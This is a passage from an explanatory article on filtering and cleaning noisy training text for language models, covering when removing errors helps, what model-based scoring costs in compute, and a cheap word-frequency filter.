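Filtering also reduces the supply of training data, which matters more as computing budgets grow. Mohri and colleagues note that the 3.8 trillion tokens left by the full DCLM pipeline are too few to train a trillion-parameter model efficiently, even with repetition. Fang and colleagues chose how often to repeat each document, rather than only whether to keep it, and got better datasets of a given size. Rewriting documents increases the supply of usable text, and Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that it may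 delay the point at which unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text.

### When cleaning pays

When errors are random, cleaning helps if they are common or if the filter removes few correct examples. The formula behind Angluin and Laird's result gives a rough estimate of the effect. On questions with two possible answers, 1,000 examples with 20% errors are worth about 360 clean ones. A filter that removes four fifths of the errors leaves 840 examples, worth about 690 clean ones. If it also removes a tenth of the correct examples, the rest are worth about 610. But if only 2% of the original 1,000 are wrong, they are already worth about 920, and the same filter would reduce that to about 870.

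A developer's budget determines how much noisy text to remove and how much to spend on removing it. The more computing power the developer has for the same text, the more sense it makes to remove only the worst noise and label or mask the rest. Mohri and colleagues cite theoretical work by Cheng and colleagues that supports this. In that work, cleaning helps a model that can't represent how the noise arises, but it is better to skip cleaning for a model that can.

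Judging every document with a capable model takes a lot of computing. In one of Sachdeva and colleagues' examples, scoring the text took 10 hours and shortened a 24-hour training run to 13.4 hours, so it saved almost no time until later runs reused the scores. Obvious junk can be removed without a capable model. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) discarded documents with an unusual mix of common and rare words, such as lists of nouns or rows of symbols. This took 15 minutes for 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU-hours for a filter based on a small language model's predictions, and models trained on the resulting text had a better average score on 20 tests. The language model filter often missed noise unlike its training data. However, the word-frequency filter rejected nearly all Chinese text when there was only 1% as much of it as English text.

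Careful checking is easiest to justify in fine-tuning, because the sets are small enough for a strong model to examine every claim and each reply teaches the model being trained what to say. In pretraining, the same care would take far more compute per useful correction. It makes sense there to remove junk with methods that use little compute and save careful checks for the text the model trains on last, which tends to influence its answers most.

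To correct a shared misconception, a developer needs information that the cleaning model lacks or doesn't use, such as a medical guideline or a record of when the bridge opened. A stronger model of the same kind may only remove the scattered errors around the misconception. Jokes, however, can often stay as they are, as long as the model can recognize them as jokes. Keeping each thread together and labeling the forum takes little work and doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are sarcastic.
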